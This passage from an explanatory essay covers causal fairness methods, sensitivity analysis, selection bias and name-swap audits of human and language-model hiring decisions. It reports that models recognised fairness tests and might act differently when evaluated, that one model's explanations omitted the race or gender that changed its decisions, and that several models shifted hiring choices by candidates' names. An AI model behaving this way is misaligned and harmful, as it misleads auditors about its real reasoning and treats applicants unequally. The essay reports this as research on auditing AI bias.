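2. Pick a threshold and compare the shares of people at or below it. If 40% would score that low with the treatment and 25% without it, the treatment must make at least 15% of people worse off.
3. Repeat this for every threshold. The largest such gap is the lower bound, and the largest gap in the opposite direction limits how many people can be worse off.
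4. Do this separately for people with the same recorded characteristics and average the results, which narrows the range.

They applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to better-off neighbourhoods. The outcome was adults' mental health and the mediator was neighbourhood poverty. They estimated that the vouchers harmed between 32% and 46% of adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty (27% to 54% after allowing for sampling error). For harm through neighbourhood poverty, the range was 4% to 94%, which is too wide to be of much use to a policymaker.

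These figures include even slight worsening. They also depend on the assumption that no hidden variable affects both neighbourhood poverty and mental health. The experimenters assigned vouchers at random, but families chose where to live, so the thrift problem could arise here too.

### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst who suspects a hidden variable can ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Kilbertus and colleagues trace this approach, called sensitivity analysis, at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

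1. Start with the nine-point gap between savers in the two groups.
2. Suppose a hidden trait raises the chance of approval by $\delta$ and is more common among group 0's savers by $\eta$. It creates a gap of $\delta\eta$.
3. Find the values that would explain the whole gap. A trait worth 60 points has to be 15 points more common in group 0, and a trait worth 30 points has to be 30 points more common.
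4. Ask people who know the business whether such a trait is plausible.

The auditor can also report a range. If experts agree that hidden traits account for at most five points in either direction, the direct effect among savers lies between −14 and −4 points, which still indicates discrimination. That five-point limit would be wrong for this bank. If the experts allow ten points, the range is −19 to 1, and the auditor cannot tell whether the bank discriminates.

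Kilbertus and colleagues adapted the idea to counterfactual fairness and tested it on the law school data. In their working model, race affects college grades and LSAT scores, grades affect LSAT scores, and the residuals, the parts of grades and LSAT scores that the model leaves unexplained, are unrelated to each other. If the model is right, a predictor that uses only the residuals is counterfactually fair. The researchers then let the residuals have a correlation $p$, as they might if family support improved both grades and scores. For each value of $p$, they refitted the equations, generated every student's grades and scores under a different race, and fed them to the original predictor. They measured unfairness as the average squared change in its predictions.

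Unfairness rose quickly as $p$ moved away from zero, changed only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. The researchers suspect that a slight misfit caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the second. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. Three residuals gave them three correlations to vary, so they used an optimiser to search for the worst combination within a given limit.

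In both datasets, the fair predictor scored better than ordinary predictors at every level of confounding, whether or not the ordinary predictors used race as an input. However, the researchers scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much their predictions would change with a student's race. The comparison therefore assumes that the fair predictor is a good standard.

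A better reason to expect this predictor to hold up is that its errors would cancel if all the relationships were linear. The hidden correlation would distort the estimated effect of grades on LSAT scores, but the estimated direct effect of race would be wrong by an offsetting amount, as in the bank example. A predictor that removed both effects would therefore still be fair. This makes counterfactual fairness less sensitive to this kind of hidden variable than path-specific fairness, which has to estimate each effect separately.

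### Training for the worst case

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the standard fairness model. A parameter $\Gamma$ limits how much the hidden traits of a group's actual members can differ from those of people in general, and $\Gamma=1$ means there is no hidden confounding. If half of all similar people belong to group 1 and $\Gamma=2$, a hidden trait can be up to a third more or less common among those in group 1 than it would be if an intervention put everyone in group 1.

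The method expresses each effect in terms of quantities that can be determined from the data and quantities that cannot. It computes the bounds by setting each unknown quantity to the highest or lowest value that $\Gamma$ allows. The researchers then train a neural network to predict as accurately as possible while keeping the worst-case effects within limits that the user sets. They tested the method on artificial data with a hidden confounder of the group and the outcome. The table gives the average bounds over five runs.

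| Training method | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Constraint that ignores hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The constraint that ignores hidden confounding removed most of the indirect effect and more than half of the largest possible direct effect. The worst-case constraint removed most of the remaining direct effect. In another experiment, networks predicted the prison sentences of drug offenders in a survey of US prisoners. An unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, and the network with the worst-case constraint predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true causal effects in that survey, so similar predictions do not show that the method removed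 the right amount of the effect.

This framework covers only hidden confounders that affect the protected attribute. In the bank example, thrift affects savings and approval but not the protected attribute, so the bounds do not apply. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* points out the same gap.

### Using data from before a treatment existed

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) examines whether patients who would die without a drug receive it at the same rate in each racial group. This avoids asking what a patient would have been like as a member of another race. But once doctors treat someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have died untreated. Records from before the drug existed help, because they show how often similar patients died without it.

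For example, suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without the drug and doctors treat 50. At most ten of those 50 did not need it, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 patients in need received it, or 44% to 56%. If doctors treated 70 of 100 patients in another group with the same risks, the range would be 67% to 78%. The ranges do not overlap, so doctors treated patients in need at different rates in the two groups, regardless of any unrecorded information they had.

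The researchers used this method to study Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, in eligible outpatients from a US database of over seven million confirmed cases. The bounds were too wide to be useful because few patients would have died untreated. The researchers therefore added a limit, $\gamma$, on how much doctors' treatment decisions could depend on whether a patient would die untreated, beyond what the records predict. If $\gamma$ is at most 1.11, the bounds imply that Black patients in need received the drug less often than white patients. The same holds for Black patients compared with Asian patients if $\gamma$ is at most 1.21.

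To judge whether such values are plausible, the researchers removed diabetes from the records and found that it changed a patient's chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. A hidden factor as influential as diabetes would not explain the gap between Black and white patients, but a slightly stronger one might. The audit also assumes that similar untreated patients faced the same risk of death before and after the drug arrived, but new variants or vaccination could have changed that risk.

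### What the Berkeley data can reject

Most analyses of the Berkeley case assume that nothing hidden affects both department choice and admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* drops that assumption, since an applicant's technical skills, for instance, could affect both. It tests three hypotheses:

- Sex is not an input to the admission decision.
- Within each department, the admission rate would be the same if all applicants were men or if all were women.
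- No applicant's result would change if their sex were different and their department stayed the same.

The second hypothesis is weaker than the others, because a department could favour some women and penalise others equally. But the paper proves that all three have the same consequences for the recorded data, known as the instrumental-variable inequalities. Let $A=1$ for women and 0 for men, $W$ be the department and $D=1$ for admission. For every department $w$,

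$$P(W=w, D=1 \mid A=1) + P(W=w, D=0 \mid A=0) \le 1,$$

and the same holds with the sexes swapped.

To see why, let $q$ be the share of all applicants whom department $w$ would admit if they applied there. If sex plays no part in the decision and has no link to hidden traits, $q$ is the same for men and women. Women who apply to $w$ and get in are all people $w$ would admit, so they make up at most $q$ of all women. Similarly, men who apply to $w$ and are rejected make up at most $1-q$ of all men. These two shares therefore add up to at most 1.

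The paper drew a million samples from the range of probabilities consistent with the data for the six largest departments, and none violated the inequalities. It concludes that the fairness of Berkeley's admissions is undecidable.

However, the test could not have found discrimination here. The largest sum in the data is only 0.26, for department C. Only 32% of the women and 12% of the men applied to that department, so the sum would have been 0.44 even if the department had admitted every man and rejected every woman. In the other five departments, it would have been lower. Because the test allows hidden traits of any strength, it cannot rule out that every woman who applied was unqualified and every man was qualified.

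The paper also bounds the direct effect of sex in each department. In department C, being a woman could have directly changed the chance of admission by anywhere from −81 to +74 percentage points. To get a narrower range from these data, an analyst has to assume a limit on how strong the effects of the hidden traits could be, as in sensitivity analysis.

The paper reaches the same conclusion about 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, where 6.6% of men and 3.7% of women received the distinction *cum laude*. A gap remains within academic fields. The awards were unfair if no hidden variable affects both field and award, but if one might, the data cannot be used to determine whether they were unfair.

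### When software proposes the diagram

Causal discovery algorithms may not settle disputes over the causal diagram, because the diagrams they produce can differ from an expert's in basic ways. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared the diagrams that four algorithms produced from records of 299 heart failure patients with one they drew with a medical expert. The expert's diagram had 27 links. The most successful algorithm found ten of them and added three others. FCI, an algorithm designed to allow for hidden variables, found seven and added four.

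The researchers then estimated the effects of gender on death with the expert's diagram and with FCI's. The direct effect was −6.9% with the expert's diagram and +3.2% with FCI's, and the indirect effect was −4.5% and +5.0%, respectively. These reversals are weak evidence, because the standard deviations under the expert's diagram exceeded 39% and neither direct effect differed clearly from zero.

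The change in the variables' roles is more informative. Ejection fraction, which measures how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was the only variable that both diagrams treated as a mediator. FCI's diagram treated all of the expert's other mediators as sources of spurious effects. A hospital that forbids indirect effects but permits spurious ones would have to correct for different variables depending on the diagram it used.

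The expert's diagram is not a reliable standard either. It came from one expert and the medical literature, and it contains loops, which the usual decomposition does not allow.

### People missing from the records

People missing from the data can bias an estimate as much as hidden variables can. Police records of searches, for instance, often cover only people whom officers stopped. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each group behave suspiciously. Officers stop all of them, but in group 1 they also stop 100 people who have done nothing suspicious. They search half of the suspicious people they stop and a tenth of the others, regardless of group.

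| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 100 | 200 |
| People searched | 50 | 60 |
| Share searched, among people stopped | 50% | 30% |
| Share searched, among everyone | 5% | 6% |

Members of group 1 are more likely to be searched, and all the extra searches are of people who gave no cause for suspicion. But if the records do not show who behaved suspiciously, police appear to treat group 1 more leniently, because the unfair stops add people whom officers seldom search and so lower the group's recorded search rate.

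*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that selection also undermines counterfactual fairness. Most causal fairness models assume that a person's group is unrelated to their background factors, as it would be in a randomised trial. In the law school data, this means that if the male applicants had been born female, they would all still have gone to college, taken the LSAT and applied, and their results would have looked like those of the actual female applicants. That is hard to believe if society discourages women from studying law, and even harder to believe for the 1950s, when far fewer women went to college.

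The three researchers accept the assumption for sex at birth in the whole population, but show that it usually fails among the people who enter a dataset. It holds if the dataset includes everyone or a random sample. Otherwise, it holds only if the effects of sex and of other characteristics on who enters balance exactly, which is unlikely. They do not accept the assumption for race even in the whole population, because a child's race is related to family income, education and neighbourhood from birth.

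They also derive a test of the assumption. If it holds among the people in the data, a woman's chance of being included must equal the chance she would have had as a man, multiplied by the ratio of women's overall inclusion rate to men's. In the UCI Adult census data that ratio is 0.475, so no woman's chance could exceed 47.5%. But the dataset includes everyone in the census records who met fixed criteria, such as working some hours and earning over \$100 a year. A woman who met them was certain to be included, so the assumption is false. Path-specific effects are generally not identifiable without it, which undermines the experiments on the Adult data by Nabi and Shpitser and those in Silvia Chiappa's 2019 paper, also called *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*.

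A company can still fit such a model and obtain a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to it. The predictor will satisfy statistical parity among the people in the data, as any counterfactually fair predictor does when nothing confounds the group, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that it guarantees nothing further. Predictors that are truly counterfactually fair may violate parity in selected data.

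### Assumptions that others can contest

Defenders of causal criteria reply that any conclusion about discrimination relies on assumptions, and that a causal model at least makes them explicit so others can challenge them. The statistician William Kruskal could object to the Berkeley analysis by naming a variable, state of residence, and explaining how it would change the result. People who treat a raw gap as proof of discrimination, or equal rates within departments as proof of fairness, also make assumptions about hidden variables, but they don't have to state them.

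Kilbertus and colleagues suggest that the parties to such a challenge first agree on how much unfairness would be unacceptable. The analyst then finds the weakest hidden confounding that could produce it, and experts judge whether confounding that strong is plausible. This is a good answer to the charge that the weaknesses of causal models are hard to see, but it depends on experts being able to judge the strength of the confounding. Few admissions officers would know whether a correlation of 0.3 between residuals is realistic. A comparison with a familiar variable, like the one with diabetes, is easier to discuss, although a hidden factor can be stronger than any recorded one.

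Better software will not remove the need for these judgements. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) trains a neural network once on artificial causal models so that it can produce bounds for new datasets without a separate derivation for each. This saves work, but correct bounds will still be wide if the data and assumptions permit a wide range of answers. When that range includes both serious discrimination and none, the result of a case depends on who has the burden of proof. Given the bounds for Berkeley's department C, whichever side had to prove its case, the university or an applicant, would lose.

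## What experiments that change the signalled group show

Hidden variables are less of a problem when researchers write the applications themselves. In a correspondence experiment, they send invented applications to employers or lenders and randomly assign each one a sign of group membership, usually a name. Because the assignment is random, no confounder can link the name to the decision.

Let $D(s,r)$ be the decision on an application with signal $s$ and other content $r$. The experiment estimates

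$$E[D(1,r) - D(0,r)],$$

averaged over the pages the researchers wrote. This is the response to the signal given everything else on the page, whether or not one accepts, as Mossé and colleagues do, that it can reveal an effect of race or gender itself.

In the thrift example, a bank that ignored group membership appeared to penalise group 1 by eight or nine points. If an auditor sent that bank pairs of applications with the same savings and the same signs of thrift, the gap between the groups would be zero, which is the true direct effect. If the bank instead gave group 1 an eight-point bonus, the auditor would find a gap of eight points. But the auditor would miss the seven-point advantage that group 1 gets from better-paid jobs, because both applicants in each pair have the same savings.

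### The résumé experiment

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which Bertrand and Mullainathan ran in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002.

1. They altered real résumés from job-search websites and sorted them into higher and lower quality, based on experience, gaps in employment and skills.
2. They chose first names that were much more common among either Black or White babies in Massachusetts birth records for 1974 to 1979. They then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that many people did not see as Black.
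3. They answered more than 1,300 job adverts, usually with two résumés of each quality. One of each two, chosen at random, got a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name.
4. They counted phone calls and emails inviting the applicant to an interview.

| Callback rate | Lower-quality résumés | Higher-quality résumés | All 4,870 résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding names | 8.5% | 10.8% | 9.65% |
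| Black-sounding names | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.45% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

A White-sounding name raised the chance of a callback about as much as eight extra years of experience did. The gap was wider for better résumés, so the average gap depends on which résumés the researchers send.

The experiment gives stronger evidence about employers as a group than about any one of them. About 83% of the adverts led to no callbacks. Some 8.4% of employers favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones, but no employer saw the same résumé under both names, so an employer in either group may have been responding to differences between the résumés rather than the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that they measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that many people find work through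 friends instead of newspapers.

### Submitting the same application twice

When software makes the decision, an auditor can submit the same application under both names and compare the two decisions, which no experiment on human employers can do. The comparison does not show what the applicant's life would have been like in another group.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 large language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real US job adverts. The two profiles in each pair differed only in the name, and each model decided, yes or no, whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black-sounding names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, two favoured them by about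 0.4 points but not significantly after correction for testing many models, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

These gaps are net figures, and many more decisions changed with the name.

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 24,024 | 24,024 |
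| Only the White-sounding name got a yes | 953 | about 1,460 |
| Only the Black-sounding name got a yes | 443 | about 2,180 |
| Share of pairs with different answers | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| Net gap | 2.1 points for White-sounding names | 3.0 points for Black-sounding names |

Researchers cannot tell from each group's approval rate alone how many individual decisions depend on group membership. Here they can count the decisions that depend on the name, but some of those decisions might also change between two White-sounding names, so the 15.2% does not measure racial discrimination.

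A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend measuring this noise and comparing any group difference with it. They asked 17 models, in 24 configurations, to assess patients' pain and decide on treatment. None of their 1,386 comparisons between a White man and another patient with the same case was significant after correction for multiple testing, and every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. Their evidence on opioids is weaker, because the first of their two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the configuration, the same White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

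### Why audits of hiring models disagree

Small changes to the task can create or remove a gap between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told every model they tested not to discriminate. With a simple hiring prompt, the gaps were close to zero. When they added Meta's name, location and published culture statement, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Removing the statement's phrases about diversity made little difference. Asking for an explanation before the decision removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all their tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

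The models' explanations did not reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less difference between groups. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White candidates differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings were 0.05 points higher for Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues found a difference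 in the same direction, but this one was not significant after correction. Qwen3.5-397B, the one model in both audits, favoured Black-sounding names by a significant 1.0 percentage point in the yes-or-no test and showed no clear preference in the ratings.

Two other audits suggest that neither a null result nor a preference for minority candidates will hold everywhere. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advert can reverse the direction of bias. Some models favoured non-White candidates when the advert used inclusive language, and some penalised them when it stressed cultural fit. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), which tested a specialised screening model on 572 CVs, found small biases, particularly in response to names.

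Bias can also enter before anyone makes a decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 invented résumés under different names. The bias appeared mainly in the summaries' evaluative language. A test of yes-or-no answers would miss this bias if a human recruiter made the final choice.

Together, the hiring audits provide little evidence that current models simply copy the preference for White names that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. They also don't show that the models are fair in general, because a model that passes an audit with one prompt may fail with the prompt a company uses.

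### What else a name conveys

A name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check how educated the mothers of children with each name were, and found that this had little relation to callback rates. They also reasoned that if Black-sounding names put employers off by suggesting poverty, a wealthier address should have helped those applicants more than others, but it did not. These checks concern employers in two cities 25 years ago. A language model may have learned different associations, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from class.

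Names also go in and out of fashion. If the names chosen for one group were most popular a decade earlier than those for the other, the experiment compares ages as well as races.

Using several names per group reduces the influence of any one of them. Suppose individual names shift a model's approval rate with a standard deviation of one percentage point, for reasons unrelated to race. With $n$ names per group, the choice of names alone gives the difference between the two group averages a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$ points. That is one point with two names per group and 0.2 points with 50. Testing more résumés with the same names would not reduce this variation. If the two lists as a whole differ in class, adding more names would not remove the effect of that difference.

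Other signals of race can lead to different conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice, and signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Three lists of names changed the models' answers in almost the same way (a correlation of about 0.99), but the effects of dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those of the other signals. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested that the model favoured Black users and others suggested that it favoured White users. A name-swap test therefore measures how a model reacts to names, and an auditor needs further tests before drawing conclusions about race in general.

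### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a fairness test might behave better than it does in use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names suggesting four different races. The models ranked all four equally every time. When the researchers later asked what such requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. The figure was 2% when the applications also differed in quality, and zero for single applications.

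This does not prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they also gave equal ranks, and suspected a fairness test just as often, when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal ranks are sensible for otherwise identical applications, so the side-by-side test cannot show whether the models have a preference. A more useful design varies the quality of the applications and balances it across groups.

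That balance can easily go wrong. In a follow-up test with reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran found average ratings of 3.01 for Black-sounding names and 3.43 for White-sounding ones. Their schedule had accidentally paired the Black-sounding names with weaker applications, which brought back the confounding that random assignment is meant to remove. Those applications had also received lower ratings under the original wording. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the gap almost disappeared.

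### Disparities that arise through qualifications

Even a perfect name-swap test does not measure disparities caused by differences in real applicants' qualifications. The bank that looks only at savings would pass, because its decisions don't depend on the name. But if prejudiced employers have reduced one group's savings, the bank's approval rates still differ by 12 points between groups. This limit matters in lawsuits such as the one against Workday, which sells screening software. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Swapping names could show whether such software reacts to names, but not how actual applicants fare under it.

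In *PopResume* (March 2026), Yu, Park and Moon try to measure both. They built résumés from public statistics so that qualifications would vary with gender and race as they do in the US population.

1. They drew people aged 18 to 44 from the 2023 American Community Survey who worked in one of five occupations. The survey gave each person's gender, race, age, state and education.
2. They predicted each person's years of work experience with a model fitted to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows US households over time, and added random variation.
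3. They drew first names from birth-name records for the person's gender and age, and surnames from census figures for the person's race.
4. They turned each profile into a résumé with fixed rules, using invented schools and employers.

The result was 60,884 résumés for nurses, teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Four language models scored the text for suitability from 0 to 100. Four models that can read images scored pictures of the résumés, with and without an artificial photograph of the applicant.

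Yu and colleagues then split the effect of gender or race on the score into three parts, each estimated with path-specific formulas. The first runs through education and experience, which they treat as business necessity. The second runs through name and state, which they treat as proxies. The third is the direct effect. The table shows how many points being a man rather than a woman added to the average score in two cases.

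| Path | GPT-4o-mini, software developers | Llama-3.1-8B, teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Education and experience | +1.63 | +0.83 |
| Name and state | −0.78 | +0.05 |
| Direct | −0.88 | +0.09 |
| Total (before rounding) | −0.03 | +0.98 |

An auditor who looked only at the total effect would clear GPT-4o-mini and suspect Llama. A name-swap test would probably lead to the opposite conclusions. With the developers' qualifications held fixed, it would reveal GPT-4o-mini's preference for women, while Llama's scores would barely change with the teachers' names. The path-specific analysis shows that the male developers' qualifications offset the preference for women in the total effect, and that the gap between teachers comes mainly from education and experience. A raw difference in average scores could differ from the total effect, because the total effect adjusts for the applicants' other demographic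 characteristics.

The full study covers 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. In six, direct and indirect effects in opposite directions left no clear total effect. In another six, only the path through qualifications was significant, in six more, only the path through proxies was, and in 53, both were. But Yu and colleagues count an effect as negligible whenever its 95% confidence interval includes zero, which may only mean that the estimate is imprecise. For example, the interval for Llama's direct effect for teachers runs from −0.39 to +0.58, which is wide compared with a total effect of 0.98.

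Yu and colleagues report direct discrimination in 49 of the 80 combinations without photographs, even though the résumés never stated gender or race. They suggest that the models inferred these from other details, such as names. That is plausible, but in their diagram an inference from a name belongs to the proxy path. The software receives only the résumé, and the rules for generating the résumé used only the recorded variables. So if two applicants had the same age, name, state, education and experience, their gender could not affect the score.

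The direct effects may come from how the researchers grouped the variables. To get stable estimates, they sorted first names into those typical of men, of women or of neither, and reduced seven levels of education to three. If men and women within one education group held different degrees, any resulting difference in scores could count as a direct effect even though it came from qualifications. Few men have names typical of women, which also makes it hard to separate the direct effect from the effect of names. For accountants scored by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the estimates are +5.3 points for the direct effect and −6.2 for proxies, which may partly be errors that offset each other. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias deliberately built into a model.

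The results for photographs are easier to interpret, because a photograph gives the model new information about gender and race that the diagram does not list as a proxy. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons. For construction laborers scored by InternVL2-8B, men's direct advantage rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points.

The estimate of the effect through qualifications has a different weakness, because the profiles come only from people who already work in the occupation. Like the law school survey, they leave out the people whom obstacles held back most, and so may understate the effect of those obstacles. Treating years of experience as a business necessity also allows any effect of career breaks on women's scores, an effect that the construction agency in the earlier example chose to forbid.
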